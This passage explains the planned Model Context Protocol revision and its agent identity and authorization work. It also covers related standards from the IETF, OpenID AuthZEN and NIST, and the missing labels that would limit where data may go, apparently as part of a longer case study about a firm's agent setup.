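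The next revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is due on 30 March 2027, pushed back from December 2026. The protocol's roadmap, updated on 16 November, makes agent identity a priority and says the current design "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". An agent that runs overnight has no such person available, and many existing servers rely on pasted keys or long-lived tokens instead.

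The planned work builds on standards from outside MCP and includes tokens bound to their holder, token exchange, and Enterprise-Managed Authorization's signed assertions, whose format the IETF is still standardising. The maintainers want to coordinate with two IETF groups, one for OAuth and one for identifying programs across several systems. Model Context Protocol's August announcement of the new priorities also mentioned agents that delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. If servers adopt all this, an employee's permissions would be more likely to carry over intact to a second agent. However, the working group was still forming in November, and the roadmap describes its contents as current thinking, not firm commitments.

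The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group has developed a standard way for a program to query a policy service about whether someone may perform an action. The firm's host, gateway and mail server could all query the same service. They would still have to describe the action in the same terms and supply the facts needed for the decision, such as the origin of a piece of text. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, whose subjects include identity and security.

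The MCP roadmap has no item for a label that limits where data may go. Most developers haven't adopted the existing labels for the intended audience and priority of content, and the roadmap suggests that the maintainers may deprecate them. A new label for customers' files could easily go unused too unless hosts had to obey it. The firm will still need a contract with the company that runs the invoice checker, and a host that removes customer data before sending the invoice.
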